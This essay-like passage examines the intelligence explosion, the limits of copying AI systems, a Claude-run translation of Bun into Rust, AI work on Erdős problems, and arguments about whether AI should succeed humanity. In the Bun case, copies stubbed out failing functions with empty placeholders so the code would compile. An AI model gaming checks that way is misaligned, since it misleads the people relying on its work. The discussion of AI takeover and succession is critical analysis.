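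The third premise needs a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds about 21 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. Chalmers doubts that they shrink this fast, because the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was small compared with the difference in what they could design. But Turing also relied heavily on earlier mathematics, so his example doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

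A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. It might be a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers counts only some of the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion as defeaters, because counting them all would make his conclusion almost trivially true. He excludes rapidly diminishing returns, for instance, because they would make one of his premises false. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, such as people banning the research or an AI+ concluding that a cleverer successor would not be in its interests.

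His argument depends very little on the claims about biological limits. It would fail if humans were already about as intelligent as anything could be, but it doesn't matter which biological limits constrain them. It also assumes that intelligence can be measured, or at least that some useful ability improves along with the ability to design better systems. For example, a program might keep improving at writing programs without ever getting much better at making peace.

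Chalmers also describes a speed explosion, using a calculation that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own subjective time. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years if physics allowed it. If each new generation of chips also takes six months to manufacture, however fast the designers think, ten doublings take about nine years instead of four. Computers would still be about 1,000 times faster, but every later doubling would take at least six months.

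### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand times as fast

The same problem arises when copies divide a task, because some steps have to wait for others. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl showed how much this matters. If a share *f* of a task can be divided among *n* workers, and the rest has to be done in sequence, the task gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

| Share that copies can divide | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
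|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can make it more than ten times as fast. With unlimited copies, the speedup is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the work that can be divided among them. This leaves out the time that copies spend coordinating, so real gains will usually be smaller. The gain from removing a limit has the same formula.

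John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors often take on larger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. Suppose a chemist has 100 hours and must spend the first ten on work such as choosing what to look for. One mind then has 90 hours to check candidate molecules, while a hundred copies have 9,000 hours between them before the same deadline. Copies therefore help most with work that can expand in this way, and much less with a single long chain of reasoning. Faster thinking would shorten the chain, but neither speed nor copies would shorten the wait in an experiment that depends on cells growing.

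Human review is another step that copies may not shorten. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes an evaluation made up of about 1,000 runs. In theory, the runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and several people check any run in which the model may have cheated. If the runs account for one day out of fourteen, making them instantaneous would make the whole process only about 8% faster.

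Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but 101 copies with the same chance who all give the same answer will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because language models choose their words partly at random and may start from different information.

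Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 show how large this effect can be. METR tested the model on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, ten attempts at a task would almost always include a success. But on these figures, extra attempts would do little for the tasks the model always failed, and somebody would still have to work out which attempts had succeeded on the tasks with mixed results.

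### How long a task AI systems can complete

METR measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon, the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR expects the system to complete half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has too few long tasks to tell a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

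A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do two days of an employee's work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and can be graded by software, and models do worse on messier work. The human times also come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew it would probably be faster. Comparisons over time need some care too, because when METR (2026) introduced its current tasks in January, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and those figures changed somewhat.

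Time horizons are very weak evidence about the value of copying, because METR deliberately leaves out work that people could easily split up. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault.

The growth in time horizons must have come from better training and design, and from more spending, rather than from running on chips instead of neurons. Older language models were just as easy to copy and never slept either, but their horizons were much shorter. Freedom from biological limits did help make that training possible, since no person could read trillions of words. It may also partly explain why AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR attributes this speed largely to agents taking fewer steps, partly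 because they need to look up less.

The effect of copying is easier to see in how people use these systems. METR (2026) reported in February that many software developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. This makes it harder to measure how much time AI saves, because the time a developer spends on one task no longer reflects how much they get done.

### Sixty-four copies rewrite a program

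In May 2026 copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he organised the work. He wanted Bun in Rust because Rust automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. He estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year to translate the 535,496 lines of code, but the copies took 11 days.

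Sumner used about 50 automated workflows, with up to four running at once and 16 copies of Claude in each. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied their corrections. At peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days. Making the new code compile and pass Bun's existing tests took most of the other nine days, so even an instant translation would have made the project only about 1.2 times as fast.

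The copies interfered with one another at first. Minutes after the full translation began, one copy set aside unfinished changes in the folder they all shared, another brought some back, and another issued a command that discards unsaved work. Sumner couldn't give each copy its own folder without running out of disk space, so he set up four folders and banned those commands. Later, one slow search froze the machine's disk for minutes.

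The copies also misunderstood an instruction in the same way. Asked to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewers to reject code that needed a long excuse, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Copies can therefore repeat a mistake very quickly, but one correction can reach all of them. The reviewers were also copies of Claude, but they caught serious bugs. Sumner had shown them only the changes, without the author's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. The different information and instructions evidently made their errors less like those of the copies that wrote the code.

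Copying clearly helped, because 64 workers who already knew both languages could divide up the about 16,000 compiler errors left after the translation. An employer could hire 64 programmers, but would be unlikely to find and brief them all within 11 days. Yet copying only multiplied an ability that came from training, and 64 copies of a model that was bad at Rust would all have been bad at it. Nobody ran the project with a single copy for comparison, so we don't know how much of the saving came from the number of copies and how much from their speed.

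The task was also unusually favourable, because the original program specified what the new one should do and a test suite with a million checks could detect many of the errors. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and most of the 11 days monitoring the copies. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral source. But the developer Simon Willison (2026) examined an installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool, found the names of 563 Rust files in it, and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

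### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics should suit digital minds even better than programming does, because a pure mathematician rarely has to wait for an experiment. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent).

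Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the test, gives each system one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Solving even two is impressive, because mathematicians had not solved either. But the score reflects what a system can do with $300, not the most it could achieve. It may also understate the system's mathematical ability, since translating a proof into Lean takes considerable work. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems, some of them outside the test.

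On 1 August OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had made ten advances in mathematics, including solutions to three Erdős problems. The mathematician Noga Alon told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". But Epoch AI points out that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their best results. Without knowing how many attempts a company made and what they cost, outsiders can't tell how much of a result is due to the model's ability and how much to the money spent.

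Lean removes much of the need to trust the model, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If AI systems produce proofs faster than mathematicians can do this, human review will become the sequential step that limits progress. The need for review was clear in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had actually found solutions that were already published. Finding them wasn't new mathematics, but it was useful, and escaping the human limit on reading probably helped.

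Fixed budgets make it easier to identify the source of progress. If next year's model solves ten of the same problems for $300 each, the gain will be due to better training or cheaper computing, since this year's model is just as easy to copy. To measure what copying adds, researchers would have to give one model one attempt at each problem, then ten, then a hundred, and see how quickly the gains shrink.

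## From greater ability to a claim to succeed humanity

Suppose that better training and cheaper computing eventually produce artificial minds that surpass people at every task that matters. Some writers conclude that these minds will take over from humans, and some that they should. Others conclude that people should build them to serve humans, who would still be slow, forgetful and mortal. Each conclusion needs its own argument. For example, someone may expect machines to take over but dread it, and someone who wants machines to cure ageing has good reason to hope that they never rule.

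### Whether most minds in the universe are artificial

In Scientific American, Rees and Livio predict that machines will take over wherever technology develops, not only on Earth. They start from a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked in the 1950s, "Where is everybody?" An advanced civilisation could have reached every corner of the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. Rees and Livio suggest that astronomers should expect to find machines rather than living creatures. Human technological civilisation is at most a few thousand years old, and machines may overtake people within another century or two and then evolve for billions of years. If aliens follow a similar path, astronomers would be very unlikely to detect them during their short organic phase.

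The conclusion holds even if few civilisations produce lasting machines. Suppose the organic phase lasts 10,000 years and the machine phase a billion, but only one civilisation in a thousand reaches the machine phase. The average civilisation then has 10,000 organic years and a million machine years, so machines still account for 99 per cent of the total. But the argument is little help in predicting what will happen on Earth, because 999 of the thousand civilisations in this example never hand over to machines.

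Machines could also fill the galaxy and outnumber living creatures without displacing people from the Earth. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), Rees wrote that the organic beings behind an alien machine might still live on their home planet. Much of his case concerns space. A journey beyond the nearest stars takes longer than a human lifetime, and electronic minds need neither air nor water. Rees also allowed that the travellers might be immortal organic creatures.

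Rees and Livio still have to explain why nobody has noticed these machines. They suggest that aggression comes from natural selection, and that electronic minds, which would not be subject to it, might lead quiet, contemplative lives. That seems doubtful, because selection can act on anything that copies itself with variations. Software minds that spread would soon outnumber those that did not. Still, some very intelligent minds might have no interest in power, which would count against the claim that intelligence inevitably brings it.

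### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

The computer scientist Richard Sutton makes that claim. He helped to develop reinforcement learning, a method by which programs learn from rewards. He gave his argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
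2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will inevitably gain resources and power.

Therefore power will pass to AI, or to people who have used AI to augment themselves.

Countries can stop a technology without a world government. In 1987 countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and many countries have banned human reproductive cloning. AI would be much harder to restrict because it is worth more to companies and armies, but an agreement would still be possible.

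Researchers might also reach superintelligence without discovering how intelligence works. Developers often can't explain why a language model gives a particular answer. This is awkward for Sutton, who welcomes succession partly because he sees it as a change from replication to design. He says parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, whereas people will understand the minds they design and be able to change them. Today's models are more like children in this respect than he suggests.

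The step from intelligence to power is the weakest of the four. Among people, the two are only loosely connected. Jay Zagorsky (2007) compared the IQ scores of about 7,400 Americans with their finances. Higher scores went with higher incomes, but after adjusting for other factors, he found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas supports Sutton better, because it involves a much larger difference in ability. But developers may have the chance to decide what machines will want, which gorillas never had with humans.

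Machines could also gain power without seeking it. Suppose one of two competing shipping companies lets an AI system set its prices and routes because the system does this better than the managers. The other has to do the same or lose customers. After some years, neither may have anyone left who could run the company without the system. The owners could still switch it off, but that would ruin them. This makes Sutton's last step plausible, but only while people compete and can't agree to keep some decisions for themselves, so the step also relies on his first claim.

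Sutton's conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because it includes augmented humans. If people with implants and AI assistants ran the world, he would be right, but many people who fear being replaced by machines would be relieved.

### Machines as descendants

Patel accepts all four steps but disagrees with Sutton about how people should feel about the result, which could be inevitable without being good.

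In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He expected them to inherit its culture instead of its genes and eventually set out on their own, while people faded away like aged parents. He thought little would have to be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about the people who came before them.

The comparison with children is partly justified. Children needn't share their parents' genes, as adoption shows, and language models learn from what people have written. But greater intelligence isn't what entitles children to take over from their parents. A daughter can inherit her father's house whatever her test scores, but high scores don't entitle her to move him out while he is alive. If machines are descendants, they might have a claim to inherit the world after humans die out, but the comparison doesn't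 give them a claim to push humans aside.

Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AI as their offspring. From "the point of view of the universe", he describes a history in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. He says people should be proud of this. Patel replies that kinship isn't much comfort. The Nazis were human, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. He adds that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolutionary had in mind.

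Sutton answers that people shouldn't feel entitled to a good position forever just because they were here first, and calls it "kind of aggressive" for them to insist that the future go their way. But people who build a successor to humanity also impose their preferred future on everyone else. He also says that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession will happen even though people disagree about how to run the world, because it would then be imposed on those who object.

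Patel suggests treating AI as good parents treat children. They don't plan a son's career, but they teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm, in case he becomes powerful. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubts it, but points out that parents raise children without settling what true morality is.

### Digital minds that get more out of life

The most detailed case for giving most of the world's resources to digital minds, in Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), depends mainly on how much wellbeing different minds could get from the same resources, rather than on their ability. The paper considers machines that are conscious and whose interests matter for their own sake. Some of these might be "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people can. In 1974, the philosopher Robert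 Nozick imagined a similar being, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total wellbeing. The monster gains more from every sacrifice than the victims lose, so utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it.

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could achieve superhuman welfare:

| Path | What digital minds could have |
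|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | New copies as fast as hardware allows |
| Cost of living | No need for food, housing or medicine |
| Subjective speed | Thousands of years of experience in one calendar year |
| Hedonic skew | A larger share of life spent in pleasant states |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce |
| Inexpensive preferences | Desires that are very easy to satisfy |
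| Preference strength | Desires stronger than any human ones |
| Objective goods and flourishing | More knowledge, deeper friendships, greater achievements |
| Mind scale | A more efficient size than that of a human mind |

They illustrate how little energy digital minds might need with a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. If the person's share counts only the body's 100 watts, each digital mind would have to run on 0.83 watts, far less than a brain uses. If it also counts heating, transport and all other uses, roughly 9,000 watts for an average American, each could draw 75 watts, so the example is reasonable if digital minds become about as efficient as brains.

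Greater speed adds less to the case for artificial successors than it seems to. Running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware, so it produces no more experience per dollar than running two minds at the original speed. Speed matters mainly to people who care more about existing individuals than about creating new ones, because a mind that speeds up gets the extra years of experience itself.

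The argument that artificial minds could feel more intense pleasure than humans starts from evolution. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating can improve its chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer could build a mind without this imbalance, though nobody knows how to build a mind that feels pleasure at all.

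Most of these paths don't require a clever mind. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, a digital mind whose only desire is that there be at least fourteen stars has a perfect life with almost no resources. A brilliant machine that felt nothing and wanted nothing would have no claim on anyone. Ability counts directly only if things like knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, or if some beings have a higher moral status than people because of their mental capacities. Shulman and Bostrom call the second possibility controversial and mostly set it aside.

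Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend replacing humans either. They point out that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. But Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving humans nothing. They think it could also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01 per cent of it would be 100 times everything people own today.

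The compromise would be hard to maintain. If every digital mind received the same basic income as a person, and minds could copy themselves freely, the payment would soon fall below what a person needs to survive. If each mind also had a vote, digital minds would control the government. Shulman and Bostrom suggest restricting copying, and compare the situation to a world where anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments in that world would probably limit births or make parents pay a deposit, so similar rules for digital minds needn't be unfair.

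The philosopher Nicholas Agar instead thinks that if super-beneficiaries would have a stronger claim to everything people own, people have a reason not to create them. Choosing not to create them is easier to defend than refusing to share with minds that already exist, because a mind that is never created can't lose anything. However, someone who believes that people have duties only to those who already exist would also have to say that there is no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change.

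### A person who never sleeps or forgets

A woman who needed no sleep and never forgot anything might be the best candidate for a job as a surgeon, but the hospital should hire her for the sake of the patients, not because her talent entitles her to the post. Nor would her talent entitle her to her colleagues' homes or votes, let alone their lives. They might choose her as their leader, but they would not wrong her by choosing someone else.

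A utilitarian might give her priority for a scarce drug, because ten years of her life contain as many waking hours as fifteen years of anyone else's. But that priority would depend on how much she enjoyed the extra hours, not on how much she could do in them. Hospitals don't rank patients by how little they sleep, so in practice most people don't accept even this claim based on welfare.

People seem to treat greater ability as an entitlement when they compare themselves with animals. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) discusses Peter Singer's view that killing a person is more serious than killing most animals because of people's "superior mental powers", such as self-awareness and rationality. If so, machines with still greater powers might seem entitled to put their own interests first. One reply is that moral status stops rising once a being is a person,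 just as everyone who passes a driving test gets the same licence, whatever their score. Another is that people's treatment of animals is a bad precedent. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as full of horrific abuses and reject it as a model for treating digital minds.

### Whether the successors would be conscious

Rees and Livio would welcome only conscious machines, because replacing people with machines that have no experiences would remove everyone who can enjoy anything. They call machines without consciousness "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that act as if they were conscious but have no inner life. They reject the idea that asking whether a machine is conscious is like asking whether a submarine swims.

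A machine would not be a welcome successor just because it was conscious. It could be cruel, or so miserable that creating it was a mistake. Patel's example of the Nazis applies here too, since they were all conscious.

Defenders of succession can answer that consciousness may not be necessary, because under some theories any agent with goals of its own has moral status. But there is no agreed theory of moral status and no agreed test for consciousness, so anyone who hands the world to machines risks leaving nobody to benefit. This is a reason to wait, because humans could still hand over control later but might be unable to undo a mistake.

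### Loyalty to humanity

Williams argues that people may put humans first without believing that humans matter most to the universe. He thinks the universe has no point of view, so nothing can be important or unimportant to it. Humans are simply more important to humans. When people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how rational the person is.

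Critics call this preference speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams argues that when racists had to defend themselves, they usually invented further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. He admits that the preference could still be a prejudice, one so deep that people feel no need to justify it.

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains Bernard Williams's thought experiment about aliens who are cleverer and better than people. The aliens conclude that the universe would be better if they removed human prejudices, or perhaps humans themselves. Williams thinks people could resist out of loyalty to their own kind, much as a small nation may resist being absorbed by a larger one. People who value only properties such as rationality would have trouble explaining why they shouldn't help the aliens.

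The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that species is an arbitrary category. He says that if people discovered that half the population was made of silicon instead of carbon, they wouldn't much mind. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with genes or chemistry, so both halves would count as human. This is a fair defence of Williams, but it weakens the case against machines. If people made of silicon can count as human, some digital minds might come to count too. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about favouring members of one's own community. They say people may have closer ties to an AI assistant than to strangers on the other side of the world.

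Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who takes in everyone's experiences, which philosophers have used to support utilitarianism. He thinks an observer who really felt all the world's suffering would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu answer that the observer would feel all the happiness as well. Grau suspects this would be little consolation. But utilitarians can add up suffering and happiness without anyone feeling it all, just as an economist can add up a nation's debts without owing them. Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of resources and welfare doesn't depend on an observer either.

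If Williams is right that there is no cosmic point of view, Sutton can't appeal to one. But *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university course notes, points out that critics of human privilege don't need one, since a person can judge from a human point of view that humans aren't more important. Someone who shares Sutton's hopes could likewise value the growth of intelligence from a human point of view. Loyalty gives other people a reason to resist succession, but it can't show that those who favour succession are mistaken.

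### Whether ethics needs a body

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2025) accepts that machines may surpass people at almost everything and may even become conscious, but he thinks they could never be fit to lead because they lack a central nervous system. He argues that people know murder is wrong because they have felt pain, fear and loss throughout their bodies. A machine, in his view, could only calculate that murder is bad, and might reverse that conclusion as soon as a new calculation came out differently. He compares such a machine to a psychopath, who can imitate sympathy to win someone's trust and then exploit that trust.

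The comparison with psychopaths also weakens Stewart's argument, because psychopaths have nervous systems. He cites evidence that people who are less sensitive to pain tend to be more callous. But in 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. The twelve often underestimated how much an injury would hurt, but recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else. Feeling pain probably helps people understand it, but it doesn't seem to be the only way to do so.

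Stewart anticipates the suggestion that engineers could simulate a nervous system. He says they would also have to reproduce what human beings learned through evolution about living together, which might take several hundred million years on a computer at least as large as the solar system. His argument, like Stiefel and Coggan's estimate of energy use, assumes that a machine has to copy the biology in detail, but a simpler process might produce the same understanding.

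He also claims that deleting a conscious machine would not be immoral, even if it begged for its life. This follows only because he defines consciousness as awareness of oneself and one's choices, which leaves out feelings. If the machine could suffer, deleting it would matter by his own standard. To show that it couldn't, he uses a thought experiment of simulating a brain with pencil and paper. He argues that the calculations would no more be conscious than a student's physics homework would have gravity. Simulated gravity pulls on nothing, but simulated arithmetic is real arithmetic, and philosophers still disagree about which of the two consciousness resembles.

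Stewart's worry about stability applies whether or not machines can feel. People can't quickly change their deepest feelings, but anyone with access to a model's parameters can train it to behave differently. That is a good reason not to give a machine power that nobody could take back, however kind it seems.

### Superintelligence as a treatment for human limits

Mortality can also be a reason to build superintelligence for people's benefit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that creating it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that shared human aims might cure diseases and reverse ageing, and people would lose that chance by never building it.

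His simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If they gained only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Efimov and colleagues estimated that mutations alone would hold the median lifespan below 200 years. With 120 years left instead of 1,400, the limit would be about 67 per cent.

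The figure of 97 per cent is based on maximising expected years of life and does not settle how much risk people should accept. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot. His model also counts only people who already exist (a person-affecting view), so it gives no weight to the future generations who would never be born if superintelligence killed everyone.

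Bostrom uses more elaborate models to work out how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In a simplified version, people have 40 years left on average, so about 1 in 40 dies each year. Suppose a year of research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 15 per cent. A person's chance of reaching the new era would rise from 80 per cent to 0.975 × 85 per cent, or about 83 per cent, so waiting would be worthwhile. If the year cut the risk only from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, the chance would fall from 95 per cent to about 94 per cent, and going ahead would be better. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers could learn most about its safety once they had it to study.

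The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from haste than most people, but he fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65. A commenter on LessWrong predicts that people will cite the paper's result to support haste, although the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom's introduction to a forum version of the paper does warn that other important factors would affect the best timing overall.

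One reason to build advanced AI quickly is that it might extend human life, so extending life by other means would weaken the case for haste. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for safer AI. The first five years would carry the usual risk of death and the other 45 about a tenth of it, so the whole wait would be about as dangerous as 9.5 years are now.

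People could also try to become clever enough to manage superintelligence safely. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the eventual transition. Such people would take decades to grow up and train. They might also one day surpass everyone else, which raises the question of succession again. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, notes that supporters of genetic enhancement tend to see nothing special in being human. If greater ability does not entitle machines to replace people, the same holds for enhanced people.

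Building machines to serve people raises a moral problem if the machines can feel. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds that want to protect human interests, and ask whether this would be wrong in the way that engineering an unborn child's desires might be. They see a difference, because a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a machine some preferences. They also think a machine could hold its preferences without inner conflict, unlike a person who feels guilty for disappointing her parents. But a servant's contentment doesn't show that the arrangement is fair if the servant has never wanted anything else. The problem wouldn't arise if engineers could cure ageing with machines that feel nothing, so a lack of feeling would be an advantage for this purpose, though not for succeeding humanity.
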